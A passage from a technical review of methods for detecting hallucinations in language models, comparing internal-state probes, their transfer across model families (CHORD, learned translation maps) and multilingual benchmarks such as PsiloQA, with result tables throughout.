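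The LoRA (low-rank adaptation) probe adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers below it. These adjust the model's internal states to make hallucinations easier to detect, but they also change what the model writes. With the default settings, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. Penalizing departures from the original model's predictions avoided this loss and lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890. The change in the model's writing doesn't matter if the adjusted model only reads text written by another model.

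The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The medical and mathematical prompts were not in the training data.

| Detector | Long answers (LongFact) | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The trivia scores overstate performance because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or never. On long answers, the LoRA probe caught 72% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones.

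The probes for the two Llama models were trained on about 25,000 answers from all five models. The probes for Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B were each trained on only 2,000 answers from their own model, yet the LoRA versions reached 0.87, 0.89 and 0.89 on LongFact. A useful probe for another family may therefore need only a few thousand labeled answers.

In another experiment, all five models answered short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Whenever a token scored above 0.5, the same threshold for every model, the system stopped and replaced the answer with an abstention. The next table gives the results per 100 questions, calculated from the published accuracy and attempt rates.

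| Model | Correct, no probe | Correct, with probe | Wrong, no probe | Wrong, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 | 9.6 | 54.9 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 | 2.1 | 54.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.4 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 9.9 |

The probes removed at least 80% of the wrong answers for every model, but also roughly half or more of the correct ones. At the same threshold, about half of the remaining answers were correct for the two Llama models, compared with 11% for Qwen.

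Without a probe, Qwen2.5-7B gave nine times as many wrong answers as Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about the same size. Llama abstained on 90% of the questions and Qwen on 21%.

### Reading text written by other models

For the cross-model test, Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of the five models on that model's own answers. To evaluate an answer by Qwen with the Llama probe, they ran Qwen's text through Llama, without generating anything, and applied the probe to Llama's internal states. The probe therefore had to transfer only to another model's text, not to another model's internal representations, a kind of transfer that failed in *CHORD*'s tests.

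All five models answered the same 2,000 test prompts, which gives 25 combinations of probe and text. In 18 of them, the model that reads the text and the model that wrote it belong to different families. Scores on another model's text were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. A probe that drops from 0.89 to 0.85 would still score well above perplexity and semantic entropy, which scored no higher than 0.76 on the Llama models' long answers.

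Probes on larger models scored higher whichever model had written the text, but every probe scored lower on text from larger models. These effects work against each other when a probe reads its own model's text, which may be why the probe on Mistral-Small-24B did no better than the one on Qwen2.5-7B.

Obeso and colleagues caution that larger models also get larger LoRA probes. With the same settings, Llama-3.3-70B has about five times as many adapter parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, which may explain part of its advantage. The amount of training data could matter too, because the researchers labeled 8,000 long answers from each Llama model and 2,000 from each of the others.

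### Training on another model's labeled answers

Researchers can also use existing labels to train a new probe. Obeso and colleagues trained one probe for Mistral-Small-24B on Mistral's answers and another on Llama-3.1-8B's. Both probes learned from Mistral's internal states as Mistral processed the text. Their AUROCs differed by no more than 0.02. The Llama set was four times as large, which could have made up for some mismatch if the probe trained on all of it.

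A team could therefore run the released answers through a newer open-weight model and train a probe on the states it produces, without generating or labeling new answers. The team would still need some labeled answers from the new model to measure how well the probe works on them.

Reusing the released labels saves money, but it can also carry the concentration on Llama into later work. Llama models wrote about 73% of the long answers collected for training. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* uses the labels for about 9,700 answers from each of the two Llama models and none from the other three. It also changes the definition, counting a whole answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of its marked entities are "Not Supported".

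In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) reused the prompts but collected new answers from Gemma-3-12B and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro label them. They trained a copy of Gemma to retract or correct its invented claims, and used probes on the original Gemma to score its attempts. The original was therefore reading text from a copy that changed during training. When the probes also monitored its output, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original. This shows that a probe can remain useful as the model writing the text changes, but both models were versions of Gemma.

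### A similar test on RAGTruth

The closest replication on other models uses answers based on documents. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) ran RAGTruth's responses, together with their sources, through Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. For each model, they averaged the internal states over the response, reduced the result to 512 numbers and fitted a linear probe. RAGTruth contains no text by Qwen, so the Qwen models processed only responses from other families.

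Pooled over all the responses, the AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894. For the Qwen readers, it rose from 0.879 at 3B to 0.884 at 7B and 0.894 at 14B. The probes all have the same number of fitted weights, so the larger readers' advantage doesn't come from larger probes. The advantage is small, and Rathmayr and colleagues did not test whether it could be due to chance.

The next table breaks down the 14B reader's results by the model that wrote the text.

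| Text written by | Responses with hallucinations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |

The average score over the six models that wrote the responses is 0.857. The pooled score of 0.894 is higher because the models' hallucination rates differ. The lower scores on the GPT models fit the finding that stronger models' text is harder to judge, but among the Llama 2 models, the smallest model's text was the hardest. The order is uncertain because each row is based on 450 responses, and only 42 of GPT-4's contain hallucinations.

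Rathmayr and colleagues then refitted the probes, each time leaving one model's text out of the training data. The AUROC changed by less than 0.005 on average, and they estimated that leaving out a model lowers it by no more than about 0.02. But text from other models in the same family usually remained in the training data. Without Llama 2 13B, the data still included text from the 7B and 70B models, and without GPT-4, it still included text from GPT-3.5.

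Only Mistral 7B has no related model in the dataset. In one version of the test, leaving out a single model's responses changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.027, so removing Mistral lowered it by at most 0.012. Other models' responses to the same prompts stayed in the training data, so this test is easier than one with a new family and new prompts.

Thresholds transferred less well than rankings. At a threshold of 0.5, the 14B reader's probe had an F1 of 0.76 on all responses but only about 0.40 on those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where hallucinations are rarer.

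Changing the dataset could also lower the AUROC more than changing the model that wrote the text. On HaluEval's summaries, which have induced errors, the AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.70, which is 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on RAGTruth's summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* reports that much of other detectors' performance on RAGTruth came from a spurious correlation in the data. Response length, one possible shortcut, doesn't explain much of the performance here. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881.

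Gemma can also be the model that reads the text. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) used linear probes on Gemma 2 models from 2B to 27B to find statements that a source does not support. The probes reached an F1 of up to 0.99 on news summaries and 0.84 on a new dataset, ContraTales.

### What the probes may be detecting

Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes mostly capture signs of factuality that don't depend on the model. This could mean that invented details share features that any model can detect in the text, such as a vague or formulaic context. Alternatively, each probe may detect whether the text agrees with the facts encoded in its own model. Models trained on much of the same web text encode many of the same facts, so a Llama probe could work well on Qwen's text even if invented details had no such features in common.

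This difference affects whether a probe works on a new model family. A probe that detects signs in the text might work on any model that writes in a similar way, but one that relies on the probed model's own knowledge would fail where the model that wrote the text has learned facts that the probed model hasn't.

The size effects fit better with the idea that the probe checks the text against what the reader model knows. Larger models know more, which would make them better readers. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger writers state true facts that a smaller reader cannot confirm. The RAGTruth results provide little evidence on this, because there the reader has the source document and doesn't need to know the facts.

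On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the probe's AUROC was similar within each entity type that had enough examples. This makes it less likely that the probe merely gives high scores to risky types, such as dates, because such a probe would do badly at separating true dates from false ones.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Masked by Consensus* that overlapping knowledge can look like a shared signal. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal states or those of another model reading the same question. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On three factual datasets, the other models' states worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three.

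The likely reason is that any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that detects that Llama will answer a question wrongly will usually be right about Qwen too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions on which the models differed, and found that a model's own states gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was modest, at 0.015 to 0.034 in a rerun that added Qwen3-32B as another possible reader. They found no such advantage for mathematics.

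These probes read only the question, while those of Obeso and colleagues also read the answer. A Llama probe given Qwen's answer could detect a wrong date even when Llama itself gets the date right. The agreement between models therefore probably explains part of the cross-model result, but how much is unknown.

The test conditions also made transfer easier. All five models answered the same kinds of prompt, the errors were all invented or misused details, and Claude labeled everything. If Claude tends to flag obscure but true facts, every probe can learn to do the same and be scored as correct on every model's text. Relabeling 224 answers with Claude Opus 4 changed the AUROC by only about 0.01, but the two Claude models may share that tendency. The five models also came out within about seven months of each other, so none had much newer knowledge than the rest.

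### Cases that would separate the explanations

The two explanations make different predictions when the reader and writer know different things, or when the error didn't come from the writer at all:

| Case | If the probe checks its own model's knowledge | If the probe detects a sign in the text |
|---|---|---|
| The writer states a true fact that the reader doesn't know | False alarm | No alarm |
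| Someone changes a date in a correct text, and the reader knows the right one | Alarm | Probably no alarm |
| The writer invents a detail about something the reader doesn't know | Alarm, for lack of knowledge | Alarm |

The last case doesn't help us tell the explanations apart, and it may be common in LongFact answers, which are full of obscure details. Averages over all entities could therefore hide a large difference in the other two cases.

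Researchers could have a newer model, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, answer questions about events in 2026, then run a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, which came out in 2024, as it reads the answers. If the probe depends on what Llama knows, it should flag many of the true statements. A more controlled test could use an Olmo model as the reader. Its training data is public, so researchers could look up whether each fact appears there and compare how often the probe wrongly flags facts the model had and hadn't seen.

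For the second case, Obeso and colleagues could test the probes on the Wikipedia passages with 904 inserted errors, which they already used to audit Claude's labels. Because a model rephrased the text and inserted the errors, the wording might contain clues to where the errors are, so the probes should be compared with a baseline that uses only surface features of the text.

Separate scores are needed for relational errors and for misconceptions that the reader and writer models learned from the same sources, because a probe that checks knowledge would tend to pass both as true. In a false claim about an award, for example, both the person and the prize may be familiar to the reader model. Adding more readers would help only if some of them had learned the correct version.

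## CHORD: detectors applied to the internal states of an unseen model family

When the probes of Obeso and colleagues check another model's answer, a second model has to read it. Using the internal states of the model that wrote the answer would take less computation, because that model has already produced them. But a team that switches models would then need to apply a probe trained on the old model's states to the new model's. *CHORD*, by Deng, Fang and colleagues, tests this kind of transfer on eight open-weight models. Ordinary probes score no better than chance, while a detector designed for the task reaches an average AUROC of 0.80.

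### Training on two families and testing on a third

Deng and colleagues define the task as follows. There are M source models, and each one answers a set of n questions. For source model i, this gives the dataset

Dᵢ = {(Q¹, Aᵢ¹, yᵢ¹), …, (Qⁿ, Aᵢⁿ, yᵢⁿ)}

Here Q is a question, Aᵢ is the model's answer, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is truthful and 0 if it is hallucinated. The detector learns from the M datasets and the source models' internal states. It must then classify a new model's answers using that model's internal states, without any labeled answers from it.

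The eight models come from three families:

- Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B
- Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3.5 35B
- Mistral's Ministral 3, in 8B and 14B versions

In the leave-one-family-out test, the researchers trained each detector on two families and tested it on every model in the third. For example, the detector tested on Llama was trained on three Qwen and two Ministral models. This is stricter than leaving out one model at a time, as Rathmayr and colleagues did on RAGTruth, because the training data includes no other models from the tested model's family.

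The prompts come from seven datasets: factual questions (TruthfulQA and TriviaQA), questions about a supplied text (HaluEval and CoQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), short Python programming tasks (MBPP), and tasks that require calling software tools (xLAM). Deng and colleagues took up to 10,000 prompts from each and set aside a tenth for testing. No test prompt appears in the training data, but the training and test prompts come from the same dataset.

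GPT-4o labeled the answers. Li and colleagues dropped abstentions from OpenHalDet, but Deng and colleagues counted them as truthful, so part of a detector's score in their evaluation can come from recognizing answers such as "I don't know". This is probably easier than recognizing an invented fact.

### Probes at the level of chance

Deng and colleagues compared CHORD with four trained detectors: SAPLMA, the semantic entropy probe, MM and LapEigvals. MM uses the difference between a model's average states for true and false answers, and LapEigvals uses the model's attention patterns. The table gives average AUROCs over all eight models and seven datasets. For the last column, the researchers trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, using the same model.

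| Detector | New family, same dataset | Same model, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Four trained detectors | 0.50–0.52 | 0.64–0.68 |
| InterrogateLLM (no training) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CHORD | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The trained detectors learn something about hallucination, because they keep part of their accuracy on a new dataset, but they lose all their accuracy on a new model family.

Methods that need no training avoid the problem. InterrogateLLM prompts the model to reconstruct the question from its answer and compares the result with the original. Perplexity averages about 0.65 and semantic entropy about 0.70. On individual models, these methods average between 0.64 and 0.74, except for asking the model how confident it is, which scores 0.52 to 0.55.

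The failure also occurs between models of the same size. In a pilot, Deng and colleagues used three 8B models, one from each family, whose internal states have the same length. Three of the trained detectors worked well on the model they were trained on but fell close to chance on the other two. In another test, a classifier trained on raw internal states scored 0.47 to 0.52 across five pairs of models, even though both models in two of the pairs came from the same family, such as Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

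### Why a direction in one model means nothing in another

Suppose two models each represent an answer with two numbers. In model A, the first number is high for hallucinated answers and the second is high for long ones. Model B stores the same information in the opposite order. A probe trained on model A puts all its weight on the first number, so on model B it detects long answers.

Real models spread each property over thousands of numbers, so a property corresponds to a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a direction from one model cannot be used directly in another because each model has its own space. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.016 in magnitude. A probe moved to another model will therefore usually give scores unrelated to hallucination,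 with an AUROC near 0.5.

Deng and colleagues also measured how similarly two models arrange the same questions. For each of 5,000 questions, they found the ten others with the most similar internal states in model A, did the same in model B, and calculated the fraction that appeared in both lists. For raw states, the average overlap was 0.03 to 0.11, compared with 0.002 expected by chance.

This low overlap means the models must differ in which examples have nearby internal states, as well as in their coordinates, partly because each model wrote its own answers. A difference in coordinates alone would not lower the overlap, because each example's neighbors are found within a single model, and rotating all of that model's states together would not change them.

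The LapEigvals result is another sign that coordinates are only part of the problem. The method uses statistics of attention patterns, which do not depend on the order of the numbers in an internal state, but it also averages 0.50 on new families.

However, one model's states can still be translated into another's when their overlap is low. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) fitted linear maps between five models and found that a translated state landed closest to the right item among 32 in 70% to 97% of cases, compared with about 3% by chance. The best map was between SmolLM2 and Mamba, even though Mamba has a different design from the other models and had ranked lowest on neighbor overlap.

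### Relations between states

CHORD relies on comparisons within one model. The distance between the states of two tokens, for example, stays the same however the coordinates are rotated. Before building the full detector, Deng and colleagues tested simple versions with fixed formulas on the same five pairs of models:

| Features given to the classifier | Neighbor overlap | AUROC on the other model |
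|---|---|---|
| Raw states | 0.03–0.11 | 0.47–0.52 |
| Relations between layers | 0.10–0.24 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Relations between tokens | 0.17–0.30 | 0.62–0.67 |
| Relations between blocks of numbers | 0.07–0.21 | 0.64–0.67 |
| All three combined | 0.15–0.30 | 0.69–0.73 |

Higher overlap did not always mean better detection. Relations between blocks have less overlap than relations between layers but a higher AUROC.

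The explanation cannot account for the whole gain. The token version uses distances only to weight the tokens' states, and the resulting average is still in the model's own coordinates. A mismatch of coordinates should harm this average as much as a plain one, yet the AUROC rises well above chance. The experiments do not identify what else contributes to it.

### How CHORD works

The full detector replaces the fixed formulas with learned ones:

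1. **Padding.** CHORD spreads each internal state evenly over 8,192 positions and fills the gaps with zeros. On a smaller scale, padding to eight positions would put a list of four numbers in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a list of three in positions 1, 3 and 6. This makes the lengths equal but does not match up the meanings.
2. **Graph.** It takes three tokens from late in the answer and three middle layers, and cuts each padded state into 64 blocks of 128 numbers. That gives 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 nodes, with a connection between every pair. Each connection records how far apart the two nodes are in layer, token and block, and how similar their contents are.
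3. **Attention over relations.** Each node takes in information from all the others, and the connections determine how much it takes from each and what it receives. CHORD then combines the nodes into a single list of 256 numbers, from which a small classifier estimates the probability that the answer is truthful.
4. **Training with a held-out model.** At each step, the training procedure sets aside one source model. It makes two trial updates on the remaining source models, one with an extra penalty and one without. It then adjusts the penalty so that the update with it does better on the model set aside.

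The last step is easier than the real test because it holds out one model rather than a whole family. For example, when Qwen3 8B is the unseen model, Qwen3 14B stays in the training data.

The next table shows the average AUROC on each held-out model, with and without the last two parts. In the version without a held-out model, the researchers trained on all the source models in the ordinary way.

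| Tested on | InterrogateLLM | CHORD without relation attention | CHORD without held-out training | Full CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.707 | 0.694 | 0.714 | 0.794 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.716 | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.709 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.803 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.728 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.726 | 0.809 |
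| Ministral 3 8B | 0.709 | 0.695 | 0.718 | 0.788 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.716 | 0.796 |
| **Average** | **0.715** | **0.708** | **0.727** | **0.804** |

Removing the attention over relations lowers performance by about 10 points, and removing the held-out training lowers it by about 8. Without either one, CHORD does about as well as InterrogateLLM, which requires no labels. Removing only the token, layer or block connections lowers the average to about 0.76 in each case.

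The version of CHORD without relation attention scores 0.71 and SAPLMA scores 0.52, even though both operate on padded states in this test. Relations between states therefore cannot be the only reason that CHORD transfers better.

Full CHORD has the highest AUROC on all 56 combinations of model and dataset. It does best on tool calls (0.86) and mathematics (0.83) and worst on Python programs (0.73). The Python results are also the least certain, because MBPP has fewer than 100 test problems, so the AUROC for a single model could be off by about 0.10 in either direction.

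The scores may be slightly inflated. Deng and colleagues chose the numbers of tokens, layers and blocks after comparing results under the same leave-one-family-out procedure, so the held-out families somewhat influenced the design. The effect is probably small, because nearby settings gave similar results.

### Changing the writer or changing the reader

Probes lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC on another model's answers in the study by Obeso and colleagues, but lost all their accuracy in the study by Deng and colleagues. The studies differ in which model processed the text. Obeso and colleagues used the same model as in training, so the coordinates of the internal states were the same. Deng and colleagues applied probes trained on one model family to the internal states of another.

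Rathmayr and colleagues had expected this second kind of transfer to fail but didn't test it. They describe each of their probes as tied to one reading model, one layer and one numerical precision.

The model that reads the text can be smaller than the one that wrote it. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to read text generated by Mistral-7B. The best detector using Qwen's internal states scored 0.242 at locating where a hallucination begins, compared with 0.221 for a detector using Mistral's own states. With simpler detectors, Mistral's own states gave slightly better results.

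The simplest choice for someone deploying a new model is to keep the old reader and its probe. This works even if the new model is closed, since the reader needs only the text. The drawbacks are that a second model has to run on every answer and that the reader's knowledge may be out of date.

A team that wants to use the new model's own states can retrain a probe on the old labeled answers, which worked well for Obeso and colleagues. Rathmayr and colleagues say that extracting the states takes under an hour per model on one data-center GPU, plus time to search for the best layer if the model's design is unfamiliar.

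CHORD would be useful to a team that receives a trained detector but not the labeled answers it was trained on. Like other internal-state methods, it cannot check closed models. Deng and colleagues did not compare it with a probe retrained on the labeled answers, so it is unclear whether CHORD would help a team that still has them.

### Translating one model's states into another's

Another option is to translate the new model's states into the old model's coordinates and keep the old probe. Researchers run the same unlabeled sentences through both models and fit a map M from the new model's states to the old model's. If w is the old probe's list of weights, then

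w · h_old ≈ w · (M h_new + b) = (Mᵀw) · h_new + constant

The weights Mᵀw therefore form a probe for the new model. Deng and colleagues did not test any probe with a learned map, so their near-chance scores show that padding is not enough to transfer a probe but don't rule out transfer by other methods.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports an early success with two small models in the same family. Probes trained on Pythia-70M and carried over to Pythia-160M by a linear map were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia-160M.

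In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested the idea across families with two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, which give 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, they fitted a rotation on 600 sentences from Wikipedia. On TruthfulQA statements, a simple probe based on the difference between average states had an AUROC of 0.82 after transfer, compared with 0.87 for the same kind of probe trained directly on the new model.

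The loss from transfer is larger when measured against the best probe. A more refined version reached 0.93 when trained on the new model but only 0.81 when transferred from the original. The transferred probe had learned finer details of the original model's states, which carried over poorly.

More flexible maps matched the two models' states more closely than the rotation did, but probes transferred with them worked less well. Average AUROC over four tasks was 0.81 to 0.85 with these maps and 0.88 with the rotation. In neutral text, about 97% of the variation lies in a quarter of the directions, so a flexible map can fit well while shrinking the other directions. About a fifth of the TruthfulQA probe's signal lies in those other directions. The rotation preserves that signal because it doesn't shrink any direction.

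Alpman and Altun also ran a leave-one-family-out test, in which they averaged the translated probes from the three other families. Averaging raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.81 to 0.82, and to 0.84 when they used 20,000 sentences to fit the rotation. Across their four main tasks, adding a second source family helped more than adding a third.

These results may not apply fully to a model's own hallucinations, because every model processed the same ready-made statements. Lee and colleagues found that a signal learned from ready-made answers failed on answers that Qwen2.5-7B had generated itself. Transfer was also weaker for a behavioral property, whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user. On that task, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for a trained classifier and from 0.78 to 0.71 for the simple probe.

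Translating a probe also saves only a modest amount of labeling. On TruthfulQA, a translated probe did about as well as one trained on 21 labeled examples from the new model. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe when the original labeled texts are available, and translating it when those texts are private or have been deleted.

Even a probe that transfers well needs a new threshold. Alpman and Altun used prompts from one dataset to set a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, then tested it on safe prompts from another. The translated probe raised false alarms on 31% of the safe prompts, and a probe trained on the new model did little better, at 27%.

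Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each state by its similarity to the same model's states for a shared set of examples, instead of fitting a map. This is much as you might locate a town by its distances from known cities. Their probes remained useful on other models for trivia, safety and mathematics, but transfer was weaker for some models and occasionally failed, even when the new model's states contained the information. In Alpman and Altun's comparison, the rotation worked better.

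### Translation on models' own errors

In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested translation on natural hallucinations, though in models that answer questions about images. They trained a probe on LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each of five other models, they used its unlabeled answers to fit a map from its internal states to LLaVA's. The table gives F1 for finding the hallucinated words. The native probes have a similar design but were trained with labels from the model they were tested on.

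| Model | Native probe | Translated LLaVA probe | Best uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 55.2% | 53.0% | 28.1% |
| InternVL2 4B | 58.0% | 55.6% | 26.4% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 53.1% | 47.2% | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.6V Flash | 54.1% | 42.1% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | – | 47.8% | 22.8% |

The translated probe beats the uncertainty scores, such as token probability, on every model. Part of this lead may come from the thresholds, which Shi and colleagues set on LLaVA's answers and kept for the other models.

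The loss from translation is about 2 points for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2 but 12 for GLM. GLM's native probe scores about as well as the other models' native probes, so its states contain a usable signal that the translated probe partly misses. A study that left out GLM would have made translation look more reliable than it is.

Reading the text with a fixed external model worked even better. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol reached an F1 of 65.8% on Qwen3.5 4B's answers when given the image, the question and the answer.

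### Three families and one research group

CHORD's average AUROC is 0.81 on the Llama models, 0.81 on Qwen and 0.79 on Ministral. The consistency is encouraging, but three families are only three tests of whether the method works on a new one. If it failed on a third of all families, it would still succeed on three randomly chosen families about 30% of the time.

The three families are also fairly similar general-purpose models from large developers, and the prompts are in English. Qwen3.5 35B adds some variety because, unlike the Llama and Ministral models in the training data, it uses only part of its parameters for each token. CHORD scored 0.81 on it. But the test includes no model as different as Mamba, and none built mainly for a language other than English.

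Deng and colleagues also tested CHORD on a new model family and on a new dataset in separate experiments. They warn that their results do not cover both changes at once, as when a team adopts a new model for a new kind of question.

All these results come from the group that designed CHORD. The code is public, so another group could repeat the test with Gemma, GLM or Granite as the held-out family. To show whether CHORD is worth its complexity, the test should also compare it with a translated probe, a fixed reader and a probe retrained on the old labeled answers, all scored on the same new answers.

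## PsiloQA and CrossHallu: smaller models and languages other than English

Nearly all the detector tests described so far used English prompts and models from large developers. PsiloQA, a 2025 dataset, has answers in 14 languages from 24 models, most of them small and seldom studied. CrossHallu, from July 2026, tests whether a detector trained on a model's English answers also works on its Arabic ones. Scores in both vary widely by language. But many models in PsiloQA answered in only one language, so its differences between languages may be due to the models.

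### How PsiloQA pairs models with languages

*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) introduces PsiloQA, which was built without human labeling. GPT-4o wrote three questions about each Wikipedia passage, from easy to hard, with reference answers. Other models answered without seeing the passages, so their errors arose naturally. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and the reference answer and marked the wrong words. One question was which company the film director Albert Herman mainly worked for. The passage names Producers Releasing Corporation, but the model answered "Albert Herman & Cie".

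A filter removed unclear or subjective questions and any answer in which the model abstained. About 70,000 answers remain, and roughly 80% of them contain a marked error, a rate that excludes questions the model declined to answer.

| Language | Answering models (share of all answers) |
|---|---|
| English | Apriel 5B (5.4%), TinyLlama 1.1B (3.3%), Pythia-Chat 7B (3.1%), SmolLM2 in three sizes (2.7%), Falcon 7B (2.4%), Zephyr 7B (1.0%) |
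| Chinese | Qwen2 7B (6.9% with Farsi), BLOOM-zh 3B (5.0%), Qwen2.5 3B (1.8%) |
| Hindi | Gemma 7B (5.9% with Basque), Sarvam-1 (5.1%), ProjectIndus (2.7%) |
| Finnish | Salamandra 7B (6.9%), Finnish Llama 7B (3.9%) |
| Swedish | EuroLLM 9B (11.7%) |
| Catalan | Occiglot 7B (9.5%) |
| Czech | Mistral 7B (7.6%) |
| Spanish | Llama 3 Neurona 8B (3.6%) |
| Italian | Modello Italia 9B (3.3%) |
| Arabic | SeaLLM 7B (3.1%) |
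| French | CroissantLLM (3.1%) |
| German | BLOOM German 6.4B (2.1%) |
| Farsi | Qwen2 7B |
| Basque | Gemma 7B |

Qwen models wrote about 9% of the answers in PsiloQA and models with Llama in their names about 11%, so the dataset is far less concentrated than OpenHalDet. These shares are approximate because the published counts by model add up to 65,806 answers, about 4,000 fewer than the dataset contains, and include only half of the nearly 23,000 English answers that Rykov and colleagues mention elsewhere.

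For ten of the 14 languages, all the answers come from a single model. Some of these models suit their language, such as CroissantLLM for French, but others are odd choices. The Catalan answers come from a Spanish-English model, and the Arabic answers come from a model built for South-East Asian languages. A high error rate in Arabic could therefore reflect the choice of model as much as the language.

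Models also differ within a language. In English, the average number of marked errors per answer ranges from 1.3 for Pythia-Chat to 2.4 for Zephyr, although longer answers may explain part of the difference. Researchers could fill in the missing combinations with the published code, s-nlp's *PsiloQA*, which lets users add any Hugging Face model by writing a short piece of code.

### Detector scores by language

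Rykov and colleagues score detectors by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of characters that both the detector and the label mark, divided by the number that either marks. If the label marks "1932" and the detector marks "in 1932", the IoU is 4/7, or 0.57.

The paper also used IoU to compare GPT-4o's labels with those of three people on 100 English answers. GPT-4o scored 0.71 against the people's combined labels, not far below the average of 0.77 between pairs of people. The paper reports no such check for the other 13 languages, where GPT-4o may be less reliable.

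| Detector | Average IoU | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| mmBERT, trained on PsiloQA | 0.62 | 0.49 (Czech) | 0.77 (Farsi) |
| ModernBERT, trained on PsiloQA | 0.59 | 0.45 (Czech) | 0.69 (Farsi) |
| Qwen2.5 32B, given three examples | 0.38 | 0.19 (Farsi) | 0.52 (Catalan) |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.37 | 0.17 (Hindi) | 0.56 (Finnish) |
| Focus (token probabilities) | 0.37 | 0.28 (Chinese) | 0.53 (Finnish) |
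| FActScore, using GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.10 (French) | 0.44 (Italian) |

The best detector, mmBERT, is a multilingual model with only 307 million parameters that reads the passage, the question and the answer. It had an advantage over the last four detectors because its training answers came from the same models as the test answers, and the same judge labeled both.

Farsi is the easiest language for mmBERT and the hardest for Qwen2.5 32B. Qwen2.5 32B may be weak in Farsi, or it may be missing errors made by a related model, since Qwen2 7B generated all the Farsi answers. Rykov and colleagues could have tested the second explanation by including Farsi answers from another model.

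They do not break down any detector's scores by answering model, although they chose about 100 test answers for each combination of model and language. In the ten languages with only one answering model, the score for the language is also the score for that model's answers in it. The IoU of 0.66 for Swedish, for example, measures detection on EuroLLM's Swedish answers.

### Transfer to Mu-SHROOM and other benchmarks

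Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition on finding hallucinated spans, covers the same 14 languages, with human labels on 1,902 test answers. Mu-SHROOM's stricter labels include only text that more than half of the annotators marked (*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). Later competitions in the series cover scientific publications in nine languages (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, *SHROOM-CAP*, 2025) and models that process images (Vazquez, Sinha and colleagues, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, 2026).

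To test whether PsiloQA is useful beyond its own test set, Rykov and colleagues trained one mmBERT detector on its English data and another on RAGTruth's question-answering data. On Mu-SHROOM's English answers, the PsiloQA detector had an IoU of 0.59, compared with 0.40 for the RAGTruth detector.

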